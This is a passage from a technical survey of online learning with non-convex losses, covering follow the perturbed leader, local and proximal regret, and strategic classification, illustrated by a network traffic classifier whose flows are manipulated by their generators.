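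4. A larger tilt never lowers the chosen weight. Raising the tilt by slightly more than G also outweighs any single loss, so the weight chosen with the raised tilt is at least as large as the one chosen with the original tilt, whether or not the total includes ℓₜ. If one plots wₜ and wₜ₊₁ against r, the area between the two curves is therefore at most GD. The probability density of r never exceeds 1/m, so the average distance between wₜ and wₜ₊₁ is at most GD/m.
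5. The expected regret is at most mD + G²DT/m. This is smallest at m = G√T, where it equals 2GD√T.

This bound is only twice the one for gradient descent on convex losses. In the moving-window example, where G is 20 and D is 1, it is about 12,600 after 100,000 rounds, or 0.13 a round. Choosing w uniformly at random loses at most 0.2 a round on average but does not improve with more rounds, whereas the FTPL bound falls to 0.013 a round after 10 million.

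The same proof also works when labels arrive late. If the losses of the last τ rounds are missing, the real learner is τ + 1 steps behind the hypothetical one instead of one step, and the bound becomes 2GD√((τ + 1)T). A delay of ten rounds makes the bound 3.3 times as large.

*Learning Minimax Estimators via Online Learning* (2020) gives another explanation of why randomness helps. If the learner chooses a probability distribution over models, its expected loss is linear in the probabilities, and therefore convex, whatever the shape of the original loss. However, the usual regret bounds grow with dimension, and the space of distributions is infinite-dimensional. FTPL avoids this problem because it draws only one random number per weight.

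### From one weight to many

When there are several weights, raising the tilt on one can also move the others. Agarwal and colleagues handle this by changing the tilt one coordinate at a time and allowing a small margin of error. Their total regret grows as T^(2/3) times a polynomial in d, the number of weights, so the average regret shrinks as T^(−1/3).

Suggala and Netrapalli improve this to T^(−1/2) by considering each weight separately. If a weight accounts for a reasonable share of the total movement between wₜ and wₜ₊₁, an extra tilt on it overcomes the new loss, much as in step 4. If it does not, its movement is small compared with the total, and they can subtract it from both sides of the inequality. Ignoring constants, reaching an average regret of 0.01 takes 10,000 rounds at the new rate and a million at the old one.

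They call the rate optimal because no algorithm can do better than √T even on convex losses. This refers only to the dependence on T. With an exact oracle, the constants in their proof give a total regret of about

22·d^(3/2)·GD√T,

where D is now the range of each weight and G the largest slope in any one weight. For a network with 1,000 weights and G = D = 1, the bound falls below one per round only after 500 billion rounds. If the losses were convex, the gradient descent bound would be d·GD√T in the same terms, and a million rounds would be enough.

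Suggala and Netrapalli also analyse an optimistic version, in which the learner adds a guess of the next loss to the total of past losses before calling the oracle. The regret then depends on how steep the difference between the guess and the actual loss is, rather than on how steep the loss is. An operator that could predict the next flow fairly well would have lower regret, but the worst case stays the same.

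### Environments that change

A fixed comparator is a weak standard if the best model changes over time. Xu and Zhang (2024), in *Online Non-convex Learning in Dynamic Environments*, therefore also consider dynamic regret, which compares the learner with the best model in each round. No learner can keep dynamic regret low in general, so their bound depends on the total variation V, which adds up the largest change in any model's loss from each round to the next.

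Xu and Zhang's first algorithm restarts FTPL every (T/V)^(2/3) rounds so that it stops relying on old data. Its dynamic regret is of order T^(2/3)(V + 1)^(1/3). With T = 100,000 and V = 100, the learner restarts every 100 rounds and the bound is about 0.10 a round, ignoring constants. If V is unknown, a second algorithm runs copies with different restart intervals and picks one at random in each round, favouring those with low past losses. It cannot average the copies' weights, as a convex method would, because the average of two good networks may be a bad one. *Online Decision-Focused Learning* (2025) uses FTPL against a fixed comparator but switches to a gradient method for dynamic regret, on the grounds that Suggala and Netrapalli's techniques are not sufficient for it. Xu and Zhang's restarts are one way to extend those techniques to dynamic regret.

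For classifying traffic, though, V is likely to be very large. When an ordinary flow follows a priority flow with similar features, the loss of many models changes sharply even though the overall mix of traffic is stable. V then grows in proportion to T, and the bound no longer guarantees anything. Xu and Zhang's third algorithm has a more useful guarantee for this case, because its regret over every interval of τ rounds is of order √(τ log T) against the best fixed model for that interval. For any 1,000 consecutive rounds out of 100,000, that is about 0.11 a round, ignoring constants. The algorithm runs copies of FTPL on overlapping intervals of different lengths, which takes up to 17 oracle calls a round when T is 100,000.

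### Losses that add up to a bowl

Sometimes the total loss has one clear minimum even though individual losses are non-convex. A new loss then barely moves the minimum, so the learner needs less noise. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Tewari (2026), in *From Non-Convex to Strongly Convex*, adapt FTPL to this case. They measure the curvature of the total loss after t rounds by Sₜ, the largest number for which the total rises at least as fast as a parabola of that curvature around every point. If no positive number satisfies this, Sₜ is 0.

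Their proof bounds the movement of the weights through the noise, as before, and also through the curvature, which limits the movement to order G/Sₜ. The smaller of the two bounds applies in each round. Before each round, the learner picks the noise level that would have minimised the regret bound so far, and the result is within a constant factor of the best level in hindsight. The regret is at most of order √T, and it falls to order log T if Sₜ grows in proportion to t. Charikar and colleagues prove matching lower bounds. In simulations with quadratic functions of ten variables and an exact oracle, the regret grew roughly like log T when at least three quarters of the functions curved upwards, while the regret of ordinary FTPL grew like √T.

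Neural networks rarely meet this condition. A function with positive Sₜ has only one minimum, whereas a network's loss generally has many, because its units can be swapped. A penalty on the distance from an earlier network breaks this symmetry, but an ordinary penalty on large weights does not, because it treats the units alike. Charikar and colleagues mention distance penalties in continual learning, where they keep a network from forgetting earlier tasks. However, the penalty counts towards the regret, so the guarantee is weaker against comparators far from the earlier network.

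### Who may see the draw

The theorems for FTPL allow the adversary to know the algorithm, all past losses and all the models the learner has played, but not the current random draw. Suggala and Netrapalli first prove their bound for losses fixed in advance and then extend it to an adversary that reacts to past models. The extension works because the next model's probability distribution depends only on past losses, so seeing earlier draws doesn't help the adversary predict the next one.

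For this reason, the learner must draw a new r in every round, even though a single r is enough for the proof. In the example with two weights, a learner that kept the same r would switch from 1 to −1 exactly when q − p exceeded 2r. After the first switch, the adversary would know this threshold and could alternate its inputs around it to make the learner lose every later round.

In Li and colleagues' terms, FTPL is safe against non-clairvoyant generators, even if they lag only one round behind. The theorems do not cover clairvoyant generators, which can still cause a loss of 2 in every round of the moving-window example. "Adaptive adversary" in a theorem about FTPL therefore refers to a weaker adversary than in Pedramfar and Aggarwal's theorem about deterministic learners, where the adversary sees the current choice.

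Secrecy may also be hard to keep in practice. Each new draw requires another call to the oracle, so an operator would be tempted to use one model for many flows. Suppose the operator keeps a uniformly random window for 1,000 flows, and the generators work out its position after ten. They can then send x = w for the remaining 990, and the average loss is almost 2.

### Whether training can replace the oracle

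The oracle can be approximate. Suggala and Netrapalli allow the tilted total loss of the returned model to exceed the minimum by α plus β times the sum of the entries of r. To keep the average regret of order 1/√T, α must be of order 1/√T and β of order 1/T. For their faster rates, Charikar and colleagues need both α and β to be of order 1/T.

These requirements are stricter than they look, because α is an error in the total loss, not in the average. For 100,000 rounds, 1/√T is about 0.003, so the average training loss over the whole run would have to be within about 3 × 10⁻⁸ of the global minimum.

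A larger error can ruin the guarantee. In the example with two weights and m = 300, the tilt separates the totals by 2r, or 600 on average. Suppose training gets the average loss to within 0.05 of its minimum. After 50,000 rounds, this permits an error of 2,500 in the total, so when p and q are nearly equal, the oracle can return either weight for almost any value of r. If it returns the weight that fits the latest flow, an adversary that alternates the inputs makes the learner lose every round, while each fixed weight loses only half of them. A real training procedure might not behave like this, but a small average error does not rule it out.

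The argument for using ordinary training as the oracle is empirical. Suggala and Netrapalli remark that stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the gradient from a few samples at a time, seems to find approximate global optima reasonably fast even for deep networks. Xu and Zhang justify their oracle in the same way. Neither paper proves this for networks, and a low training loss does not guarantee the accuracy that the theorem requires.

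Gradient descent can get stuck on small networks. Suppose the network with two ReLU units starts with both weights at 0.1, and every flow is a priority flow with x = −1. Both units then output 0 and the loss is flat, so only the tilt moves the weights, and it pushes both further up. Gradient descent therefore never reaches a negative weight, and its loss stays at 1 per flow although a loss of 0 is possible. Larger networks and random starting weights make this failure less likely. Random starting weights would also make the trained network harder to predict, but the proof relies on the noise to keep the chosen model stable from round to round, and randomness in the training procedure does not ensure that.

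Even a perfect trainer would need a lot of computation, because FTPL calls the oracle once per round on all past data. A run of 100,000 rounds means training 100,000 networks on an average of 50,000 flows each. ROLC-NC takes only one gradient step per round.

### When the data react to the model

FTPL bounds external regret, and its oracle trains on the features that arrived. In Chen and colleagues' example with the classifiers h and h′, any learner with low external regret must play h′ in nearly every round, although h has the lower error rate in use. A better optimiser would not solve this problem, because it would only find h′ more reliably.

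The learner can use FTPL to aim for low Stackelberg regret if it knows how generators respond and gives the oracle the loss ℓₜ(w, x̂ₜ(w)), which includes the response to w. This substitution was a problem for ROLC-C because it made the loss non-convex. FTPL allows non-convex losses if their slope is bounded, and its regret bound then applies to Stackelberg regret.

This version also lets the generator see the drawn model before altering its features, because the loss function already includes the generator's response to every possible w. Only the sequence of flows, including their true features and classes, must be independent of the draw. So with the information that ROLC-C uses (the generators' preferences and costs, and which flows were malicious), a learner with a good enough oracle would have a guarantee against clairvoyant generators.

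The non-convex cost found earlier has a single trainable weight u between −1 and 1, and its steepest slope is about 4.4. If all flows are like the one in that example, the expected Stackelberg regret is at most 0.06 a round after 100,000 rounds. A gradient method that starts at u = 0 stays there and has a regret of about 0.98 a round. However, Li and colleagues' classifier has 400 weights, and even with G = D = 1, the general bound exceeds 1 a round for the first 32 billion rounds.

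A neural network adds two difficulties. Without a formula for the generator's response, the oracle would have to compute the response to every network it considers. And if generators care only about the label, the loss can jump when the decision boundary moves out of their reach, so the slope of the loss is unbounded.

Methods for a finite list of classifiers do not need the slope condition. *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* gave an earlier regret bound of order T^(2/3)(ln|H|)^(1/3) over T rounds, for |H| classifiers and an adversary that fixes the order of generators in advance. Hutton, Melrod and Shao (2026), in *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification*, improve this to √(T ln|H|), even if the adversary chooses each generator after seeing the learner's current probabilities. Ignoring constant factors, for a network with 1,000 weights of 32 bits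 each, the bound on average regret falls to 0.1 after about 2.2 million rounds instead of 22 million.

The method is easiest to follow when some classifier on the list is perfect. In most rounds, the learner draws a classifier at random from those with no known mistakes. In a random fraction √(ln|H|/T) of rounds, it accepts everyone. No generator then has a reason to manipulate, so the learner sees the true features and can test all the classifiers at once. If many of the remaining classifiers are wrong about a flow, a round that accepts everyone eliminates many of them. If few are wrong, the classifier drawn in an ordinary round is unlikely to make a mistake.

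With 1,000 classifiers and 100,000 rounds, the learner accepts everyone in about 830 rounds. With all the settings of the network above as classifiers, it would accept everyone in 47% of rounds. The method must also track every classifier and assumes the learner knows which alterations are possible. Hutton and colleagues show that randomness cannot help much in very long runs with a perfect classifier. After about dΔ² rounds, where d is the Littlestone dimension and Δ the largest number of alterations open to a generator, any learner can be forced to make on the order of dΔ mistakes.

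### Generators that know only the probabilities

An operator could instead publish the probabilities and keep the draw hidden until the generator has sent its features. One might expect this to be safer, but as mentioned earlier, regret can then grow in proportion to T. In the example that *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* uses to prove this, a generator with a central packet size can switch to any of Δ outer sizes, and one with an outer size can switch only to the central one. Each classifier on the list accepts a single outer size. The adversary chooses the next flow as follows:

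- If the central size has at least an even chance of acceptance, it sends an undeserving flow with an outer size, which can move to the centre.
- Otherwise, if some outer size has at least an even chance, it sends an undeserving flow of that size.
- Otherwise, it sends a deserving flow of the central size, which has less than an even chance wherever it goes.

The learner is wrong at least half the time, but at most one classifier on the list is wrong in each round. For Δ = 10, the best classifier is therefore wrong in at most a tenth of the rounds, so the regret is at least 0.4 per round.

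Showing the draw helps here because deserving generators can adapt to it. If the operator draws one of ten classifiers, a deserving generator that sees the draw switches to the size that classifier accepts. Otherwise, it has to guess. In Li and colleagues' game, honest generators never adapt. If only undeserving generators manipulate, and the probabilities of drawing each classifier stay the same, hiding the draw cannot improve their chances, because they could use the same strategy after seeing the draw.

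*The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) shows that, for a single feature, published probabilities can even beat every deterministic classifier. Suppose priority is worth 1, moving a feature costs the distance moved, and flows are equally likely to be at −0.6, 0 and 0.6. Only those at 0 deserve priority. As in the earlier example where each deserving flow had an undeserving one on either side, no deterministic classifier is right more than two thirds of the time. Let the operator instead accept flows at 0 with probability 0.6, falling linearly to zero at −0.6 and 0.6. Moving to 0 would cost an undeserving generator 0.6 and give it only a 0.6 chance of priority, so it has no reason to move. The operator refuses all undeserving flows and accepts 60% of the deserving ones, for an accuracy of 87%.

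The operator has to stick to these probabilities even though, once nobody manipulates, it can recognise the deserving flows exactly. If it then accepted them all, undeserving generators would move to 0. The advantage also does not extend to the worst case online. *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* gives an example in which an adversary can force an error rate of about a quarter even when the probabilities give no generator a reason to move.

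Geary and Gouk (2025), in *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, extend the idea to any number of features and any class of classifiers, including neural networks. The best randomised classifier is never worse than the best deterministic one, because a randomised classifier can put all its probability on a single deterministic classifier. They argue that the best randomised classifier is strictly better if the best deterministic classifier makes some mistakes and there are two equally good classifiers that generators cannot game at the same time.

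For example, suppose each of two classifiers checks a different feature, priority is worth 2, and faking either feature costs 1.5. If generators know which classifier will be used, they gain 0.5 by faking the feature it checks. If a fair coin toss chooses the classifier, faking one feature wins priority only half the time, which is worth 1 on average, and faking both costs 3, so generators fake neither. A single classifier that checked both features would deter them equally well, so randomness adds less when the class of classifiers is rich.

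The proof assumes that generators respond to a classifier in the worst possible way for it, which fails if deserving generators have to adapt. Suppose two classifiers each accept a different packet size, and all flows have a third size but can easily switch to either. If 90% of flows deserve priority, each classifier alone has an error rate of 10%. Choosing between them by coin toss raises the error rate to 50%, because generators have to guess which size will be accepted. No other mixture gets below 10%, so randomising brings no benefit even though both of Geary and Gouk's conditions hold.

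They also conclude that a randomised classifier needs no more training data than a deterministic one. One step of the proof swaps the order of an average over datasets and a maximum over possible responses, which is not valid in general. The gap between true and measured error averages zero for any fixed response, but the average of the largest gap over all responses is usually not zero. Even if the result holds, it concerns samples drawn independently from one distribution and gives no regret bound.

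### Adversaries that cannot aim precisely

Smoothed analysis puts the randomness in the data. It assumes the less precise adversary described earlier, whose samples have a density of at most 1/σ times that of a reference distribution. This adversary cannot force a learner to make endless mistakes by sending samples ever closer to the threshold. After ten halvings of the interval from 0 to 1, the range of possible thresholds is about 0.001 wide. If σ = 0.1 and the reference distribution is uniform on the original interval, the next sample falls in that range with a probability of at most 1%.

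In the moving-window example, a smoothed adversary with σ = 0.5 can cause an expected loss of at most 0.4 a round even if it sees w, compared with 2 for an adversary that aims exactly. Some fixed w has a loss of no more than about 0.2, so keeping the draw secret is still worthwhile.

*Oracle-Efficient Online Learning for Beyond Worst-Case Adversaries* gives a form of FTPL for this setting. The learner adds artificial samples to the past data, drawn from the reference distribution and randomly labelled, instead of tilting the loss. With one oracle call per round, it achieves sublinear regret for classes of finite VC dimension, without requiring the loss to have bounded slope. Each call uses on the order of T/√σ artificial samples, which is about a million for T = 100,000 and σ = 0.01.

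Whether network traffic is smoothed in this sense depends on the feature. Delays along the route add noise to the gaps between packets, but a sender can set packet lengths exactly. The condition also becomes much weaker when there are many features. If noise keeps a sender from confining any of 100 independent features to less than half its normal range, the sender can still raise the joint density to 2¹⁰⁰ times the reference. The learner would then need about 10²⁰ artificial samples per call. An operator could add its own noise to the features, but the regret bound would then compare models on the noisy features, where the best model may be less accurate.

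## Local regret and stationary points

Follow the perturbed leader needs a near-perfect optimiser because external regret compares the learner with every other setting of the weights. In *Efficient Regret Minimization in Non-Convex Games*, Hazan, Singh and Zhang (2017) propose local regret, a goal that ordinary gradient methods can reach. For a fixed non-convex loss, the usual guarantee is that gradient descent finds a nearly stationary point, where the gradient is close to zero. Local regret is the online version of this guarantee.

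Let Fₜ be the average loss over the last n rounds, counting losses before round 1 as zero:

Fₜ(w) = (ℓₜ(w) + ℓₜ₋₁(w) + … + ℓₜ₋ₙ₊₁(w))/n.

Then

Local regret = Σ ‖∇Fₜ(wₜ)‖².

Local regret has no comparator. If the weights have to stay in a convex set, it uses a projected gradient instead of the ordinary gradient. The size of the projected gradient is the distance the learner would move in one projected step, divided by the step size. It is also zero at a boundary point where the loss decreases only in directions that leave the set.

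### The algorithm and its window

The learner of Hazan, Singh and Zhang does the following in each round:

1. It plays wₜ and observes ℓₜ.
2. Starting from wₜ, it takes gradient steps on Fₜ until the gradient is no longer than δ/n, where δ is a chosen tolerance.
3. It plays the resulting weights in the next round.

The regret proof is short. Going from Fₜ₋₁ to Fₜ adds ℓₜ/n and removes ℓₜ₋ₙ/n. If no loss has a slope above G, this changes the gradient by at most 2G/n. The gradient of Fₜ₋₁ at wₜ was at most δ/n, so the gradient of Fₜ there is at most (δ + 2G)/n, and

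Local regret ≤ (δ + 2G)²T/n².

The proof that step 2 ends also requires bounded losses whose gradients change at a rate of at most β. The total number of gradient steps is then of order Tn. With n = 100, T = 100,000 and all constants equal to 1, the local regret is at most 90, or 0.0009 a round. The learner takes up to about 400 gradient steps a round on average, each on 100 flows.

The bound makes no assumption about how the adversary chooses ℓₜ, so it covers clairvoyant generators even though the learner is deterministic. It also extends to late labels. If the learner lacks the last τ losses, the gradient can change by 2(τ + 1)G/n before the learner catches up. In the example, a delay of ten rounds raises the bound to 0.053 per round.

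The window is necessary because no learner can know the slope of a loss it has not yet seen. Hazan and colleagues prove a lower bound using a single weight w between −1 and 1. The adversary tosses a coin to choose between the losses w and −w, then cancels the chosen loss with its opposite in the next round. Stretches of n such rounds alternate with n rounds of zero loss. After each coin toss, Fₜ is therefore the new loss divided by n, and the expected local regret is at least about T/(8n²). Without averaging (n = 1), the regret grows in proportion to T. These losses are linear, so non-convexity does not cause the difficulty.

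The upper and lower bounds both shrink as 1/n². Local regret can be sublinear only if the window grows with T, but a longer window makes the learner slower to react when traffic changes.

A simpler version takes a single step per round, using noisy gradients of the last n losses. Its expected local regret is at most (8βM + σ²)T/n, where M bounds the size of the losses and σ² is the variance of the gradient estimates. With n = 100 and β = M = σ² = 1, the bound is 0.09 per round. The method is close to how people train networks in practice, with small batches from a store of recent samples.

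Hallak and colleagues extend local regret to losses with an added convex penalty g that may have corners, such as one proportional to the absolute values of the weights. Their proximal-gradient step, with step size η, starts at the current weights w and moves against the gradient of the smooth part to a point u. It then moves to the z that minimises ηg(z) + ½‖z − u‖². The distance from w to z, divided by η, replaces the size of the gradient. For example, if the smooth part has slope 0.1 at w = 0 and the penalty is 0.2|w|, the gradient step moves w to −0.1η and the second step returns it to 0, so w = 0 counts as stationary.

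Their bound is (2/n²)(δ²T + V), where V is the sum of the squared differences between the gradients of losses n rounds apart. V is small if the losses repeat with period n, as total traffic demand might from day to day. Individual flows do not repeat in this way, so for a traffic classifier V would normally grow in proportion to T.

Two papers cover cases closer to a manipulated network. *Online Optimization of Difference-of-Convex Compositions with Smooth Mappings* (2026) allows the loss to be a non-smooth function of a smooth map, such as the hinge loss of a network with smooth units, and keeps the 1/n² rate. *Achieving Better Local Regret Bound for Online Non-Convex Bilevel Optimization* (2026) studies losses that depend on the solution of a second optimisation problem, as a classifier's loss depends on a generator's best response, and proves a lower bound of order T/n² for this case too.

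### Zero local regret on a dead network

Gradient descent can get stuck on a two-layer ReLU network of any size, as it did earlier on the network whose two units both output 0. Packet lengths and durations are never negative, so if all the first-layer weights and constants are negative, every unit outputs 0 on every flow and the hinge loss is always 1. The gradient in the first-layer weights is zero, as before, and so is the gradient in each second-layer weight, because it is proportional to the unit's output. The local regret is therefore zero for every window length and every sequence of flows, even if other weights in the same network would have given zero loss.

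If the network adds a trainable constant to its score, the learner can still adjust that constant. It then learns which class is more common, but nothing from the features.

ReLU networks do not satisfy the theorem's smoothness condition, but smooth networks have bad stationary points too. One example is the network v·tanh(wx), where tanh is an S-shaped function that is 0 at 0. At v = w = 0, the logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−y·N(x))), is 0.69 on every flow and has zero slope in both v and w. Hazan, Singh and Zhang give a second algorithm that uses curvature to leave points where the loss bends downwards in some direction. It can move the tanh network away from v = w = 0, because raising both weights together lowers the loss on a priority flow with positive x. It would not help the dead ReLU network, whose loss is flat in every direction.

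Manipulation can make a unit permanently inactive. Suppose the network is max{0, wx} with w = 0.5, and an ordinary flow arrives with its feature increased to 2. The score is 1, the loss is 2 and the slope is 2, so a gradient step of size 0.5 moves w to −0.5. The unit now outputs 0 for every positive feature and never recovers. Averaging the slope over a window gives some protection. If the other nine flows in a window of ten are priority flows with x = 1, the average slope is −0.7, and the learner raises w instead.

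A stationary point can be the point with the highest loss. In the moving-window example, suppose the peak of the loss is slightly rounded. A generator that always sends x = wₜ then keeps the learner at the peak, where the gradient is zero. The learner never moves, loses almost 2 in every round and has zero local regret.

Low local regret therefore means only that, in an average round, no small change to the weights would have much reduced the average surrogate loss on the last n recorded flows. If the gradient has length 0.03 and β = 1, moving the weights by 0.1 could lower that average by at most 0.008. Low local regret does not bound the loss or the number of errors. It also does not compare the classifier with networks whose weights are far from the current ones, or account for what generators would have sent to a different network.

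### Local regret under convex losses

Even when every loss is convex, low local regret does not imply low external regret. In the sequence on which follow the leader failed, the hinge losses after the first round alternate between 1 + w and 1 − w, so over a window of even length they average to 1 for every w. Once the first loss has left the window, follow the leader incurs no further local regret, even though it loses 2 per round, whereas a fixed weight of 0 loses 1.

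Hallak (2026), in *A Stationarity-Based Regret Framework for Time-Varying Nonconvex Composite Optimization*, uses a similar sequence to show that windowed local regret can stay small while dynamic regret grows in proportion to T, and concludes that the windowed measure is unsound. Dynamic regret is a harsh standard because it compares the learner with the best model for each round, but the follow-the-leader example supports the same conclusion for a fixed comparator.

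Hallak's alternative drops the window and adds up the lengths of the proximal gradients of each round's own loss. For convex losses, a small sum implies low dynamic regret. But an adversary that reacts to the learner can keep each length above a constant, so the sum can be sublinear only if the losses change slowly, meaning that the largest change in the gradient between consecutive rounds, summed over all rounds, grows more slowly than T. Traffic that switches between priority and ordinary flows violates this condition, just as it made Xu and Zhang's bound on dynamic regret uninformative.

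### Local equilibria and proximal regret

Local guarantees are more useful in games between several learners, where the usual equilibria may not exist or may be too hard to compute. Hazan, Singh and Zhang define a smoothed local equilibrium as a joint choice at which every player's payoff, averaged over the opponents' last n moves, has a gradient of length at most ε. If all players use a learner with low local regret, they reach such an equilibrium in some round. With two players, 2n rounds and the constants used above, ε is at most 6/n, so 1,200 rounds are enough for ε = 0.01.

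Cai, Daskalakis and colleagues (2024), in *On Tractable Φ-Equilibria in Non-Concave Games*, give a guarantee about losses instead of gradients. They ask how much a player could have gained by applying one fixed rule to all its past choices, such as shifting every weight vector by the same small amount. Suppose the rule φ never moves the weights by more than δ, and the gradient of the loss changes at a rate of at most L. The tangent then differs from the loss by at most Lδ²/2 over that distance, so

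ℓₜ(wₜ) − ℓₜ(φ(wₜ)) ≤ gₜ·(wₜ − φ(wₜ)) + Lδ²/2.

This replaces step 6 of the convex proof, the only step that failed for networks. If all players use gradient descent, then after on the order of 1/ε² rounds, no player could have gained more than ε + Lδ²/2 per round from any such shift. The equilibrium is the whole record of play, treated as a probability distribution over joint choices, rather than a single network.

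*Proximal Regret and Proximal Correlated Equilibria* (Cai, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) extends this to a much larger family of rules. Each rule sends w to a point z that minimises f(z) + ½‖z − w‖², where f can be almost any function, convex or not. Proximal regret compares the learner's loss with what it would have lost after applying the rule in every round, whereas Hallak and colleagues' proximal-gradient measure does not compare losses. If f is 0 at one point and infinite elsewhere, the rule always gives that point, and proximal regret is external regret. If f is linear, the rule is a shift.

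For convex losses, gradient descent has a proximal regret of at most DG√T for all these rules at once, the same bound as for external regret. The proof tracks the minimum of f(z) + ½‖z − wₜ‖² over z instead of the squared distance to a fixed comparator. This minimum varies by at most D²/2, so the terms cancel as before, even though the rule gives a different point in each round.

The function f may be non-convex, but the full guarantee requires the losses to be convex. In games with smooth non-convex losses, Cai and colleagues prove only the local version, which covers rules that move each choice by at most δ and has the same error of ε + Lδ²/2.

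The extra term is unavoidable for gradient descent. In the game (x − y)², where one player chases and the other flees, L is 2 and the term is δ². If both players start at 0.5, both gradients are zero and neither player moves, but the fleeing player would gain exactly δ² by moving δ. More computation would not help much in general, because the 2024 paper proves that getting substantially below order δ² is NP-hard if every rule that moves by at most δ is allowed.

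The corresponding regret bound for the classifier alone holds whatever the generators do, but its value depends on the smoothness of the loss. With L = 1 and δ = 0.1, the extra term is 0.005 a round. If the peak in the moving-window example is rounded over a width of 0.01, L is 4,000 and the extra term for δ = 0.1 is 20, ten times the largest possible loss. A dead network also meets the guarantee whenever δ is too small to revive a unit.

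The choice between an optimisation oracle and a local guarantee also arises when the regret accounts for opponents' reactions. In *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (2026), this regret is non-convex because it multiplies strategies from consecutive rounds. The paper proposes using either an oracle, as in follow the perturbed leader, or a convex approximation around the strategies played.

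### When small gradients imply low loss

A local guarantee becomes a global one if a loss F with minimum F* satisfies

½‖∇F(w)‖² ≥ μ(F(w) − F*)

for some positive μ and all w. This is gradient dominance, also known as the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition after two authors who published it in 1963. Karimi, Nutini and Schmidt (2026), in *The Polyak-Łojasiewicz Paper*, review its uses and limits. It allows non-convex functions such as w² + 3 sin²(w), but every stationary point has to be a global minimum.

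If every windowed average Fₜ satisfies the condition, the learner's total excess loss on these averages is at most its local regret divided by 2μ. With a local regret of 0.0009 a round and μ = 0.1, the bound is 0.0045 a round. But μ can be arbitrarily small. Karimi and colleagues also note that the sum of two gradient-dominated functions need not be gradient-dominated, so checking the condition for each flow would not establish it for the average.

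Gradient dominance of the averages does not guarantee low loss on the next flow either. In the follow-the-leader example, every average is constant, so the condition holds trivially, yet the learner incurs twice the loss of a fixed weight. A bound on external regret would follow if the learner's weights also changed very little over a window, because each flow's loss would be nearly the same at the old and new weights.

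Standard network losses cannot satisfy gradient dominance everywhere. If some other weights fit the data perfectly, then for the dead network the left-hand side of the inequality is 0 and the right-hand side is μ. Karimi and colleagues cite a series of papers that prove local versions. The earliest of these cover only very wide networks that fit all their data.

Manipulation can destroy gradient dominance even for a linear classifier. In the earlier example of ROLC-C's non-convex cost, the slope is zero at u = 0, where the cost is 3, but the cost falls to 2.02 at u = ±0.447.

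Some results for data that react to the model do not require the loss to be convex in the weights. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) analyses repeated retraining when each deployed network changes the next batch of data. It assumes that the data are not too sensitive to the model and that the loss is convex in the network's predictions. The aim is a stable network, one that is best on the data produced by its own deployment. A stable network need not have the lowest error rate. In Chen and colleagues' example, the stable h′ has an error rate of 0.25, while the unstable h has an error rate of 0.20.

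According to *Stochastic Optimization Schemes for Performative Prediction with Nonconvex Loss* (2024), that analysis also requires solving a non-convex training problem exactly at every step. The 2024 paper uses stochastic gradients instead, but only seeks weights for which the gradient is zero on the data that results from deploying them. The dead network meets this condition because its gradient is zero on any data.

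The nearest global result for altered inputs is for adversarial training, in which the learner trains on the worst alteration of each sample within a given distance. *Over-parameterized Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Plevrakis and colleagues, 2020) proves that adversarial training reaches a low training loss for ReLU networks whose width grows only polynomially with the number of features. An earlier proof, in *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks* (2019), needed exponential width. Both results apply to a fixed training set that the learner can revisit, and neither establishes gradient dominance for a network that learns online from manipulated flows.

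## Ways to make learning with a network convex again

The regret proof requires a loss that is convex in whatever the learner adjusts, but the learner does not have to adjust every weight of a network. A network's hinge loss is convex in the weights of its last layer and in its output scores. In a very wide network, it is nearly convex in all the weights while they stay close to their starting values. Each of these facts has led to global guarantees for networks. But generators alter features, not weights or scores, so a method can restore convexity and still leave the classifier easy to manipulate.

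### Training only the last layer

Li and colleagues suggest a fixed non-linear transformation φ, which can be a network that the operator trained beforehand, with its last layer removed. The classifier then applies its weight matrix A to φ(x) instead of x, and updates only A. In the packet-length example, φ could output max{0, x − 1}, max{0, −x − 1} and a constant. With a suitable A, the classifier would then give priority to both very short and very long packets.

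ROLC-NC's bound on external regret still holds when φ(x̂) replaces x̂, because the proof does not depend on where the classifier's inputs come from. The operator can also tighten the bound by rescaling φ(x) to length 1. In the earlier calculation, generators could lengthen the feature vector and so raise Q, the limit on the gradient, to about 24. With rescaling, Q is at most about 3.7, and the bound after 100,000 rounds with a delay of ten falls from 0.96 to 0.15 a round.

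The learner is compared with the best last layer for the same φ, and that layer may be poor. If φ gives the same output for a priority flow and an ordinary one, no last layer can tell them apart. The operator can retrain φ from time to time, but the guarantee then starts again. If the regret over T rounds is at most c√T, splitting the run into K equal blocks raises the bound on the total to c√(KT). With 100 blocks, the bound is ten times as large, though the learner is compared with the best last layer in each block.

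As with raw features, low external regret does not imply low Stackelberg regret. It does imply something weaker about the classifier in use. Let P(x) be the set of altered features that a generator with true features x can afford to send, whatever the model. The recorded features x̂ₜ belong to P(xₜ), so a comparator's loss on them is at most its worst loss on P(xₜ). For every fixed last layer w, therefore,

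Σ ℓₜ(wₜ, x̂ₜ) ≤ Σ max over z in P(xₜ) of ℓₜ(w, z) + Regret(T).

The learner does not need to know P(x), and the generators may be clairvoyant. If some last layer has a low loss on everything the generators could send, the learner's loss will be nearly as low or lower. Otherwise, the inequality is of little use.

Whether such a layer exists depends on how much φ stretches distances. If φ never increases a distance by more than a factor of S, a generator that moves its features by r can change the score by at most S·r times the length of the weight vector. Three layers that each stretch distances fivefold give S = 125, so a move of 0.01 could change the score by 1.25 if the weight vector has length 1. Training φ for accuracy alone does not limit S.

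A learner could minimise the loss with the generator's response included, as ROLC-C does, but the frozen map can make this loss non-convex. Dong and colleagues proved convexity for linear classifiers when only undeserving generators manipulate and the cost is a squared distance. Suppose such a generator has true feature 0, a manipulation cost of 0.25 times the squared distance, and the score v·max{0, x − 1}. For v up to 1, moving far enough to raise the score costs more than it gains, so the generator stays at 0 and the hinge loss is 1. For larger v, it moves to 2v. The loss is 2.32 at v = 1.1 and 2.68 at v = 1.2, but a convex loss with the same values at v = 1 and v = 1.2 could be at most 1.84 at v = 1.1. Replacing the ReLU unit with x would make the loss 1 + 2v², which is convex.

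### Very wide networks

A sufficiently wide network behaves almost as if its features were frozen, even when the learner trains its first layer. Consider a two-layer network with m units,

N(x) = (a₁σ(w₁·x) + … + aₘσ(wₘ·x))/√m,

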